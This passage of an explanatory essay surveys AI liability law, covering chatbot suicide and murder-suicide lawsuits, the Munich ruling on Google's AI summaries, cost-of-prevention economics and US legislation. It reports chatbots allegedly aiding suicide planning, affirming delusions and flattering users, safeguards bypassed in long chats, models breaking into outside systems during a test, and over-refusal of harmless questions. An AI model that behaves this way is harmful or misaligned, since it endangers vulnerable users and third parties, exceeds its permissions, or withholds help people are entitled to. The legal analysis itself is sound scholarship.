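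The same court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, because a pilot uses it as a tool, much like a compass. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one too. A chatbot shares features with both the guide and the chart. A user who asks it about mushrooms gets text, as a reader of the guide would, but no author chose the words, and the software composes them to answer that person's question.

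Judge Conway did not cite *Winter*, though she relied on similar rulings about video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. The companies in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive a chatbot's output. Judge Conway let them rely on their users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she found that they had compared chatbots to video game characters without explaining why a language model's words count as speech. She drew on a social media case in which Justice Barrett doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI model is used to select what to remove.

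In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE objects that this analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, because people value being able to read a text whether or not they know who wrote it, and a company that could be sued over any upsetting answer might block all conversations about suicide, including helpful ones.

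The families can reply that they are suing over the app's features. A court can make a company pay for a missing age check without objecting to anything a character said. Suing over features also helps the families with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), this approach has already worked in lawsuits over social media addiction. But it protects speech only if judges limit the families to claims about features, and Garcia's complaint objected to what the characters said as well as to how the app worked.

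#### A settlement before the evidence

The parties never tested these arguments at trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed "in principle" to settle, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the agreement also covered the two founders, and that the same defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available at the time.

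The settlement also left Google's role undecided. Judge Conway had let Garcia argue that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped distribute a defective product. The judge relied partly on warnings from Google's staff that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

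### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family alleges that he began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. They allege that it eventually helped him plan his death, and call this the predictable result of "deliberate design choices".

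Raine's family says OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages, yet the conversations continued. If that is true, the system had the same weakness as the Therac-25, which displayed an error code and then let the technician carry on. A stronger design would have used those flags to interrupt the conversation or bring in another person.

#### What OpenAI means by misuse

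In its answer, filed in November 2025 and quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company also relies on its terms of use, which require users to follow its usage policies. Those policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

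OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and offers misuse as a fallback, though headlines made misuse sound like its whole case. The passage on misuse begins with the condition "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death. Defendants commonly list every defence they may want later. The kinds of misuse OpenAI lists have different legal effects.

"Unauthorized" refers to the terms of use. A user who breaks them may be in breach of contract, but a manufacturer can't fix a defective design by prohibiting the use that leads to harm. Carlos Osorio was not using his saw's guard, and the jury still held Ryobi liable. As a safety measure, a term of use is comparable to a warning sign, and this one works only if a teenager in a crisis obeys it.

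Calling the use "unforeseeable" would help OpenAI more, because makers do not have to design for uses they could not have expected. But that claim is hard to reconcile with the ban. A company that bans a use has evidently thought of it, and if its software also looks for signs of that use, it expects to find some. OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it did not foresee how one user would get past its safeguards in long conversations, which the evidence could support or refute.

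OpenAI also says misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". The words "in part" allow for comparative fault, where a jury divides the blame between the parties. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 67 percent of the blame on the adult driver, but a jury would probably be more reluctant to blame a distressed 16-year-old.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reported. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alert parents if a teenager may be in distress. The controls are good evidence that a safer design was possible, but they do not prove that it would have saved Raine, especially since a parent has to know about them and turn them on.

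#### Twelve cases before one court

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated Raine's case with 11 others against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which discussed eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In four of these, the families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide. That law requires a deliberate act, so the families will have to show more than careless design.

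Because the cases have been coordinated, the same court will consider for all of them whether ChatGPT is a product. Coordination did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and a court that agreed could end the product liability claims, though not necessarily the negligence claims.

The plaintiffs also attack what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". They say OpenAI built a system that pleases users by agreeing with them, which is dangerous when the user is delusional or suicidal. This alleged defect is the hardest to classify because it shows only in the chatbot's words but comes from decisions that affect every conversation.

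Testing could help to separate design from content. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 conversations with a simulated user who holds a delusion, and one version endorsed the delusion in 300 of them while the other did so in 30. The plaintiffs could then point to a measured property of the product and to an alternative that performs better, much as Osorio could point to SawStop. They would still have to prove that the difference contributed to the death, but not that any particular sentence was unlawful.

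### Victims who never used the chatbot

The misuse defence is weaker when the victim was not the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that followed, which allege that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not delusional and confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him.

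The executor of Adams's estate sued in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to throw out the federal suit, arguing that it duplicated the state one. He refused in April 2026, reasoning that a chatbot might encourage delusions that lead a user to harm others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, so a decision in one case might not settle the other. His ruling was procedural and did not address whether either allegation was true.

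OpenAI could tell a jury that Soelberg broke the terms of use and had struggled with alcohol, but neither point would put any fault on his mother, who had agreed to no terms and could not have closed the conversation. Like the couple beside the parked car in *Benavides*, she depended entirely on what the user and the designer did. OpenAI's better argument is that Soelberg committed the killing himself. Congress made a deliberate crime the only legal cause of the injury in gun cases. No such statute protects chatbot developers, so a court would have to decide whether the violence was foreseeable and how much the chatbot contributed to it.

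Florida's Attorney General sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*. The complaint opens with a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." A state can bring such a case without being a relative or a customer, and it can seek to change how a product works for everyone.

Florida's attorney general has also been investigating OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. He alleges that the gunman consulted ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime and that it gave factual answers anyone could have found in public sources. If the answers were that easy to find, withholding them might have changed little. The reply is less convincing if the questions, read together, would have alarmed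 a person, because a chatbot, unlike a library book, might detect the pattern.

### Users who should have checked

Courts hold users responsible when checking is their job. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judges have since punished many other lawyers for the same mistake. Lawyers owe the court a check of their citations, and they can look one up in minutes, so the duty falls on people able to perform it. These rulings do not clear the developer, because nobody had asked the judge in *Mata* to decide whether OpenAI was liable.

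In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life's American company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and helped her write a series of meritless court papers. The insurer says it had to spend money answering them, and it wants OpenAI to pay. Like Adams, the insurer was not the user. But the woman chose to file the papers, and courts can already penalise people who abuse the legal process.

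#### The Munich ruling

German judges considered a more ordinary user, someone reading the AI summary above Google's search results. In January 2026, anyone who searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" could read that the company was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected them.

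Google argued that users could check its AI summaries by following the links, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. A regional court in Munich rejected this defence on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The court also said the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

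The Munich judges treated the summary as Google's own statement, because it went beyond the sources and only Google controlled the algorithms. German courts usually protect search engines from liability for other people's pages until someone reports an obvious violation. The judges saw less reason for that protection here, since Google can compare its summary with the pages behind it. They left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint. The publisher and a company it owns had complained on 2 February, and a similar summary was still appearing eight days later.

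Figures in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) suggest that checking would often fail anyway. The startup Oumi found that 91 percent of Google's AI summaries were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of the correct ones. The share that was both correct and supported was therefore

0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40

A user who followed every link could confirm only about 40 percent of the answers. About half (0.91 × 0.56 ≈ 0.51) would be true but unsupported, and the user could not easily tell them from the false ones. A publisher described in an answer is the most affected, but it can't check at all because it doesn't know who is reading about it.

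The ruling is narrower than the headlines implied. It is an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating specific false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and awards no damages. It rests on the publishers' right to their commercial reputation, so it does not settle whether a chatbot is a product. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

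A Berlin court took the opposite view four days later. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. Grünecker prefers this approach and warns that treating every summary as the provider's own statement would encourage excessive blocking.

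The Berlin reasoning makes sense when a summary repeats its sources accurately, since the injured company can then sue whoever wrote them. In the Munich case, no source had made the false claim, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue if they could not sue Google. Google told Xpert.Digital that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

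## Whether AI developers should pay for what users do

Judges in the chatbot cases have to work with existing law, but legislators can change it. Legislators have to decide who should pay when someone uses an AI model carelessly or maliciously and another person gets hurt. Some people think the developer of a general-purpose model is no more responsible for that harm than a laptop maker would be. Others think developers should pay because they can prevent the harm most cheaply, or because nobody else has enough money.

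### Is an AI model like a laptop?

In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng calls the idea of "laptop safety" obviously flawed, because people can use a laptop well or badly but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe. He thinks the same is true of AI, so he wants to stop harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes and unreliable medical diagnoses, and leave the underlying technology alone. According to Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ng argued in June 2024 that only specific products built on a model should give rise to liability.

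Ng accepts that some products are unsafe whoever uses them, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. This weakens his comparison, because AI models can also behave dangerously when nobody is misusing them. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into an outside company's systems without any user asking them to. Developers also influence what a model says through training, whereas a laptop maker has no comparable influence over what people type. As a result, two models can respond very differently to the same delusional user.

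In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful because it doesn't know the context. A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write legitimate emails.

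Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, to be outside the model.

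The essay allows a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. It also recommends that companies that host models monitor accounts, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's intentions than one does. Developers now have more of this context than they did in 2024, especially when they vet their users. The essay also plays down the danger of biological weapons, arguing that the information is already online and the laboratory work is the hard part. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give significant help with such weapons.

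*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects mainly to its sweeping conclusion, arguing that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division. Traditional safety engineers study a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on roads with a particular layout and speed limit, while people who work on frontier AI usually study dangers that go beyond any one setting, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make bombs.

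Even if a developer cannot prevent a harm inside the model, it could still be made to pay for it, which would give it a reason to fund monitoring and other outside defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of misuse, since developers profit from beneficial uses. But Narayanan and Kapoor see no legal tool for enforcing this and call the question of responsibility "extremely messy".

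### Why the designer might pay for users' mistakes

The case for making designers pay starts with ordinary mistakes. Pilots of one wartime bomber kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. The remedy was a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever, which let pilots feel which one they were holding. When millions of people use a product, the designer can expect that some will always be tired or distracted and a few will misuse it on purpose, even though nobody knows in advance who they will be.

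Making a company pay for harm also differs from banning its product. Suppose sparks from a steam train sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. A ban would prevent the fires but also end the rail service. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it will keep running trains as long as they earn more than the damage costs, and it will reduce the sparks if that is cheaper than paying. An AI developer that had to pay for harm could also keep selling its product, at a higher price. This works only if the company pays roughly what the harm costs. Punitive damages, which make up most of the verdict against Tesla, can push the payment far above that.

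The farmer might prevent the fires more cheaply by planting clover, which burns less easily. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest solution whoever the law made responsible. If the railway were liable, for instance, it would pay the farmer to plant clover. But an AI developer can't negotiate with millions of users or the strangers they might harm. Many economists and lawyers therefore want to put the cost on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

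An important objection to making developers pay is that it treats malice too much like carelessness. Putting a rubber wheel on an aircraft's landing-gear lever works because pilots want to pull the right lever, whereas a criminal will look for a way around any safeguard. The criminal could also prevent the harm at no expense by not committing the crime, so he is the least-cost avoider. This is a good reason to make him pay first, but victims will get nothing from him if he has no money.

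### Working out who can prevent harm most cheaply

Suppose a million people use an AI product and have 100 accidents a year, each of which costs $1 million. If every user takes more care, at a cost of $50 each in time and effort, half of the accidents stop. If the developer changes the design, at a cost of $30 per user, 80 percent of them stop. (All the figures are invented, and the fourth row assumes that care would also prevent half of the accidents left after the design change.)

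| | Prevention | Remaining accidents | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Users take care | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design change at $30 | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Design change at $30, and users take care | $80 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Design change at $120 | $120 million | $20 million | $140 million |

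The developer is the least-cost avoider here, meaning it can prevent accidents for less money than users can. The design change costs $375,000 for each accident prevented, compared with $1 million for care by users. If the developer has to pay for accidents, it will spend $30 million on the design change to avoid $80 million in claims. If users were then careful as well, their care would cost another $50 million and save only $10 million.

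Now suppose the design change makes the product less useful, perhaps because it refuses too many harmless medical questions, and each user loses $120 worth of help. Preventing an accident by design now costs $1.5 million, which is more than it costs users to prevent one. The design change would leave everyone combined $40 million worse off than doing nothing. A developer that had to pay for every accident would keep the old design, pay $100 million a year and probably add about $100 to the price.

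The users' advantage is small, because their care costs exactly as much as it saves. If care cost $40, it would be worth taking, but users who expected the developer to cover all their losses would have little reason to take it. Comparative fault addresses this by reducing compensation for careless victims.

The answer depends heavily on how much usefulness is lost, which is probably the hardest figure to estimate. CPSC could look up the price of a replacement saw brake, but a refused question has no market price. The answer can also differ between safeguards. An age check might delay adults by a few seconds, while a complete ban on discussing suicide could deprive many people of help.

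Negligence and strict liability can lead to the same design decision in this example. A court applying negligence could call the developer careless for not spending $30 per user to prevent $80 of harm, but not for refusing to spend $120. But strict liability makes the developer pay for the $20 million in accidents that remain after the cheap design change, while negligence leaves that loss with the victims.

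### When the misuser cannot pay

Suppose a man who owns $100,000 uses an AI model to cause $10 million of harm. If only he is liable, his victims recover at most 1 percent of their losses. Lawyers call such a person *judgment-proof*. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't deter him from causing more than $100,000 of harm, since he has nothing more to lose. The threat of prison may still deter him, but imprisoning him doesn't compensate his victims.

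If ten such people misuse the model each year, they cause $100 million of harm and can pay for only $1 million of it. A safeguard that costs $20 million and stops half of them would prevent $50 million of harm. A developer that owes the victims nothing has little financial reason to pay for the safeguard, apart from protecting its reputation.

Guns raise the same problem, because someone who carries out a mass shooting can rarely compensate the victims. If gun sellers had to pay what the shooter could not, they would want to know their customers better. They might require buyers to have insurance, and insurers would then charge risky buyers more or turn them away. A law that only required gun owners to buy insurance would not affect someone who steals a gun, but a shop that had to pay for harm done with stolen guns would have a reason to buy better locks. American law mostly shields gun companies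 from such claims.

The equivalent precautions for AI developers would be vetting users and protecting the model's weights from theft. But developers that give models away couldn't raise prices to cover the cost of liability, and would have little control over who uses the models. Liability for misuse could therefore discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, including harmless ones. It would also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a rare disaster over more customers, while smaller ones would have to buy insurance.

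Different harms may call for different liability rules. If a typical misuse causes a few thousand dollars of damage, it makes sense to hold the user liable, since he controls what he does and can usually pay. If misuse could cause billions of dollars of damage, it makes more sense to hold the developer liable. Much of the disagreement over AI liability is therefore about how much harm people expect AI to cause.

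#### When the developer cannot pay either

A big enough disaster would bankrupt even a large developer. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, imagines a company with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures. The first of these adds the cost of the programme to the expected damage, and the second adds it to what the company can expect to pay under strict liability.

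| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society as a whole. But the company can lose only the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability the basic programme costs it the least.

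Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the company a better incentive, because the company owes nothing if a court finds that it took reasonable care. If the advanced programme met that standard, the company would pay $50 million for it and have no liability afterwards, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic programme.

His figures are less helpful for the comprehensive programme. Even if a court required it, the company would do better financially by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million instead of $200 million. The company might decide otherwise to protect its reputation, but neither liability rule would be enough by itself. Legislators could require the comprehensive programme directly, or require insurance for the full $200 billion, if anyone would sell it.

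### Negligence or strict liability?

Most legal scholars who write about AI liability have favoured rules stricter than negligence. But Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. He worries mainly that strict liability would discourage developers from giving models useful abilities.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay just because the model taught well. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university should pay, and the original developer should pay only if it had reason to expect the carelessness.

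A developer also receives only part of the benefit its model produces. Suppose a model is worth $300 million a year to society and causes $100 million of harm, but its developer earns $60 million. Strict liability would lead the developer to withdraw the model, although society is $200 million better off with it. Supporters of strict liability, such as the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggest that governments subsidise AI development that has wide benefits.

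Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop developers from blocking useful answers. Telling someone the safe dose of a common medicine may help a parent or help someone plan an overdose. A strictly liable developer has to pay if the answer leads to harm, but gets the same subsidy whether it answers or not, so it will be tempted to refuse too often.

Ramakrishnan also rejects the view that developers owe nothing for misuse, which he calls "indefensible", citing Ng's 2024 post. A developer could be negligent, for example, if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected a suicidal user's distress. He thinks judges should perhaps dismiss many weak claims early, but he leaves open how far the developer's duty should extend. This is a large gap in a theory of liability for misuse, since many disputed cases fall between the coding teacher and the ignored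 warning signs.

#### Repairing negligence

Present negligence law usually gives people no claim for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might get nothing. The same could be true of a child who suffers severe distress after a sexual conversation with a chatbot. Ramakrishnan wants developers to have a duty to guard against AI behaviour that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it.

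Victims would also struggle to prove what a company did wrong internally. He would let a jury infer carelessness from certain malfunctions alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to kill himself. The developer could then try to show that it had been careful. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability in the worst cases without making developers pay every time a clever thief misuses their software.

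Weil thinks negligence law still fails when a model does something that current science could not predict or prevent, because the developer had no precaution it should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model may itself be careless. He quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". He has also found no lawsuit over dangerous model behaviour in which a developer claimed the behaviour could not be predicted or prevented. The developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI does in *Raine*.

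This is a good answer for a model that is clearly too dangerous to release. It is less reassuring when the benefits are large and the risk is uncertain, because a jury would have to weigh the model's value to millions of people against one family's loss, instead of just comparing two saw designs as the jury did in Osorio's case.

Liability can also discourage safety research. A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use to show it knew about the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries about this because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that liability alone is not enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone gets hurt.

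### A negligence shield for users

Pearson's *Whodunit?*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes that users should not be liable for mere carelessness. It gives the example of an elderly blogger whose AI tool invents a scandal about someone. He publishes it in good faith, the post goes viral, and he is sued for defamation. Under the proposal, the blogger would be liable only if he was at least reckless, meaning he thought of the danger and ignored it. Claims for carelessness would be brought against the developer instead, or against the company that marketed the model if that was a different company.

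A user would lose the protection in any of three situations:

- He has technical expertise in AI.
- The same model has already caused similar harm while he was using it.
- He deliberately uses a model that is obviously designed to be dangerous, such as an AI pornography generator.

Pearson calls developers the least-cost avoiders of accidental harm. A user who doesn't know which requests are risky might avoid many harmless ones to be safe, whereas the developer can look for patterns across all its users and block a few. This argument is convincing for the blogger's invented scandal, but weaker when the user can easily check the output. For example, a client who loses a case because her lawyer filed invented citations might have to sue the AI company, although the lawyer could have looked up the citations in minutes.

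The proposal also has a loophole, which Pearson presents as an advantage. He says a developer could make new users take a tutorial, which would give them enough knowledge to lose the liability shield. The developer could then shift liability back to its users without making the model any safer. The apprentice carpenters' injury rates suggest that good training helps, but a ten-minute tutorial for a chatbot would probably help much less.

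Under Pearson's scheme, developers would not have to pay for reckless or malicious misuse. He compares them to gun makers, who sell dangerous tools but are not held responsible for what criminals do with them. The victims of the man with $100,000 could therefore still recover only what he owns.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered this question in SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from "causing or materially enabling" critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Because the bill included "enabling", a developer could have been responsible for what somebody else did with its model. The state's Attorney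 General could have sued developers that broke the law.

The bill also kept the original developer of a covered open-weight model responsible for any version that someone else retrained for less than $10 million. Supporters could say that the developer had created the dangerous ability and should consider misuse before publishing the weights. Opponents feared that no company would release an open-weight model if it were responsible for strangers' changes.

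Ng opposed the bill because it regulated the technology instead of its applications. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing in a letter that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is fair against any threshold based on cost or computing power. The second makes sense for hiring or medical diagnosis, but not for help with a weapon, because the person misusing the model chooses the setting and has no reason to tell anyone.

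California's next law on frontier models, SB 53, focused on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Ramakrishnan also lists two California laws on liability. AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding blame by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for children.

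### Illinois considers a shield and passes an audit law

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected some AI developers from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The bill covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, provided they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

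A developer that was merely careless would therefore have owed nothing for a disaster that killed 100 people, but might have owed damages for one that killed 50. The least-cost avoider argument supports the opposite rule, since users are least able to pay for large disasters. The best argument for the bill is that a single disaster could bankrupt a useful company, but a cap on damages or a shared insurance fund could limit that risk and still provide some compensation for victims.

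OpenAI supported the bill, saying it focused on the most serious risks and could help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should also hold companies accountable. OpenAI later disavowed the bill.

The bill that became law was SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), it requires large developers to report on their models' risks and to have outside experts audit their safety. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May.

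The two companies could agree on audits probably because a company can budget for an audit much more easily than for a jury's verdict. An audit also makes developers look for risks, which addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that some avoid doing so. An audit does not by itself compensate victims, who still have to rely on negligence and product liability law.

### Congress is pulling in both directions

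Some proposed federal bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits, while others would make them easier to sue. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield a developer from many lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails, and the shield would not cover recklessness. The shield suits a case like *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers could easily have checked the citations, but it is harder to justify when a doctor relies on a diagnosis she has no practical way to verify.

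Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act that September. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles, so families' claims would no longer depend on whether their state's courts regard a chatbot as a product.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump had warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later some of them, including Illinois, were increasingly doing so. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

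Neither Senate bill had become law by mid-2026. Ramakrishnan, writing around then, found that ordinary negligence was still the only kind of injury liability that clearly applied to AI developers in the United States.
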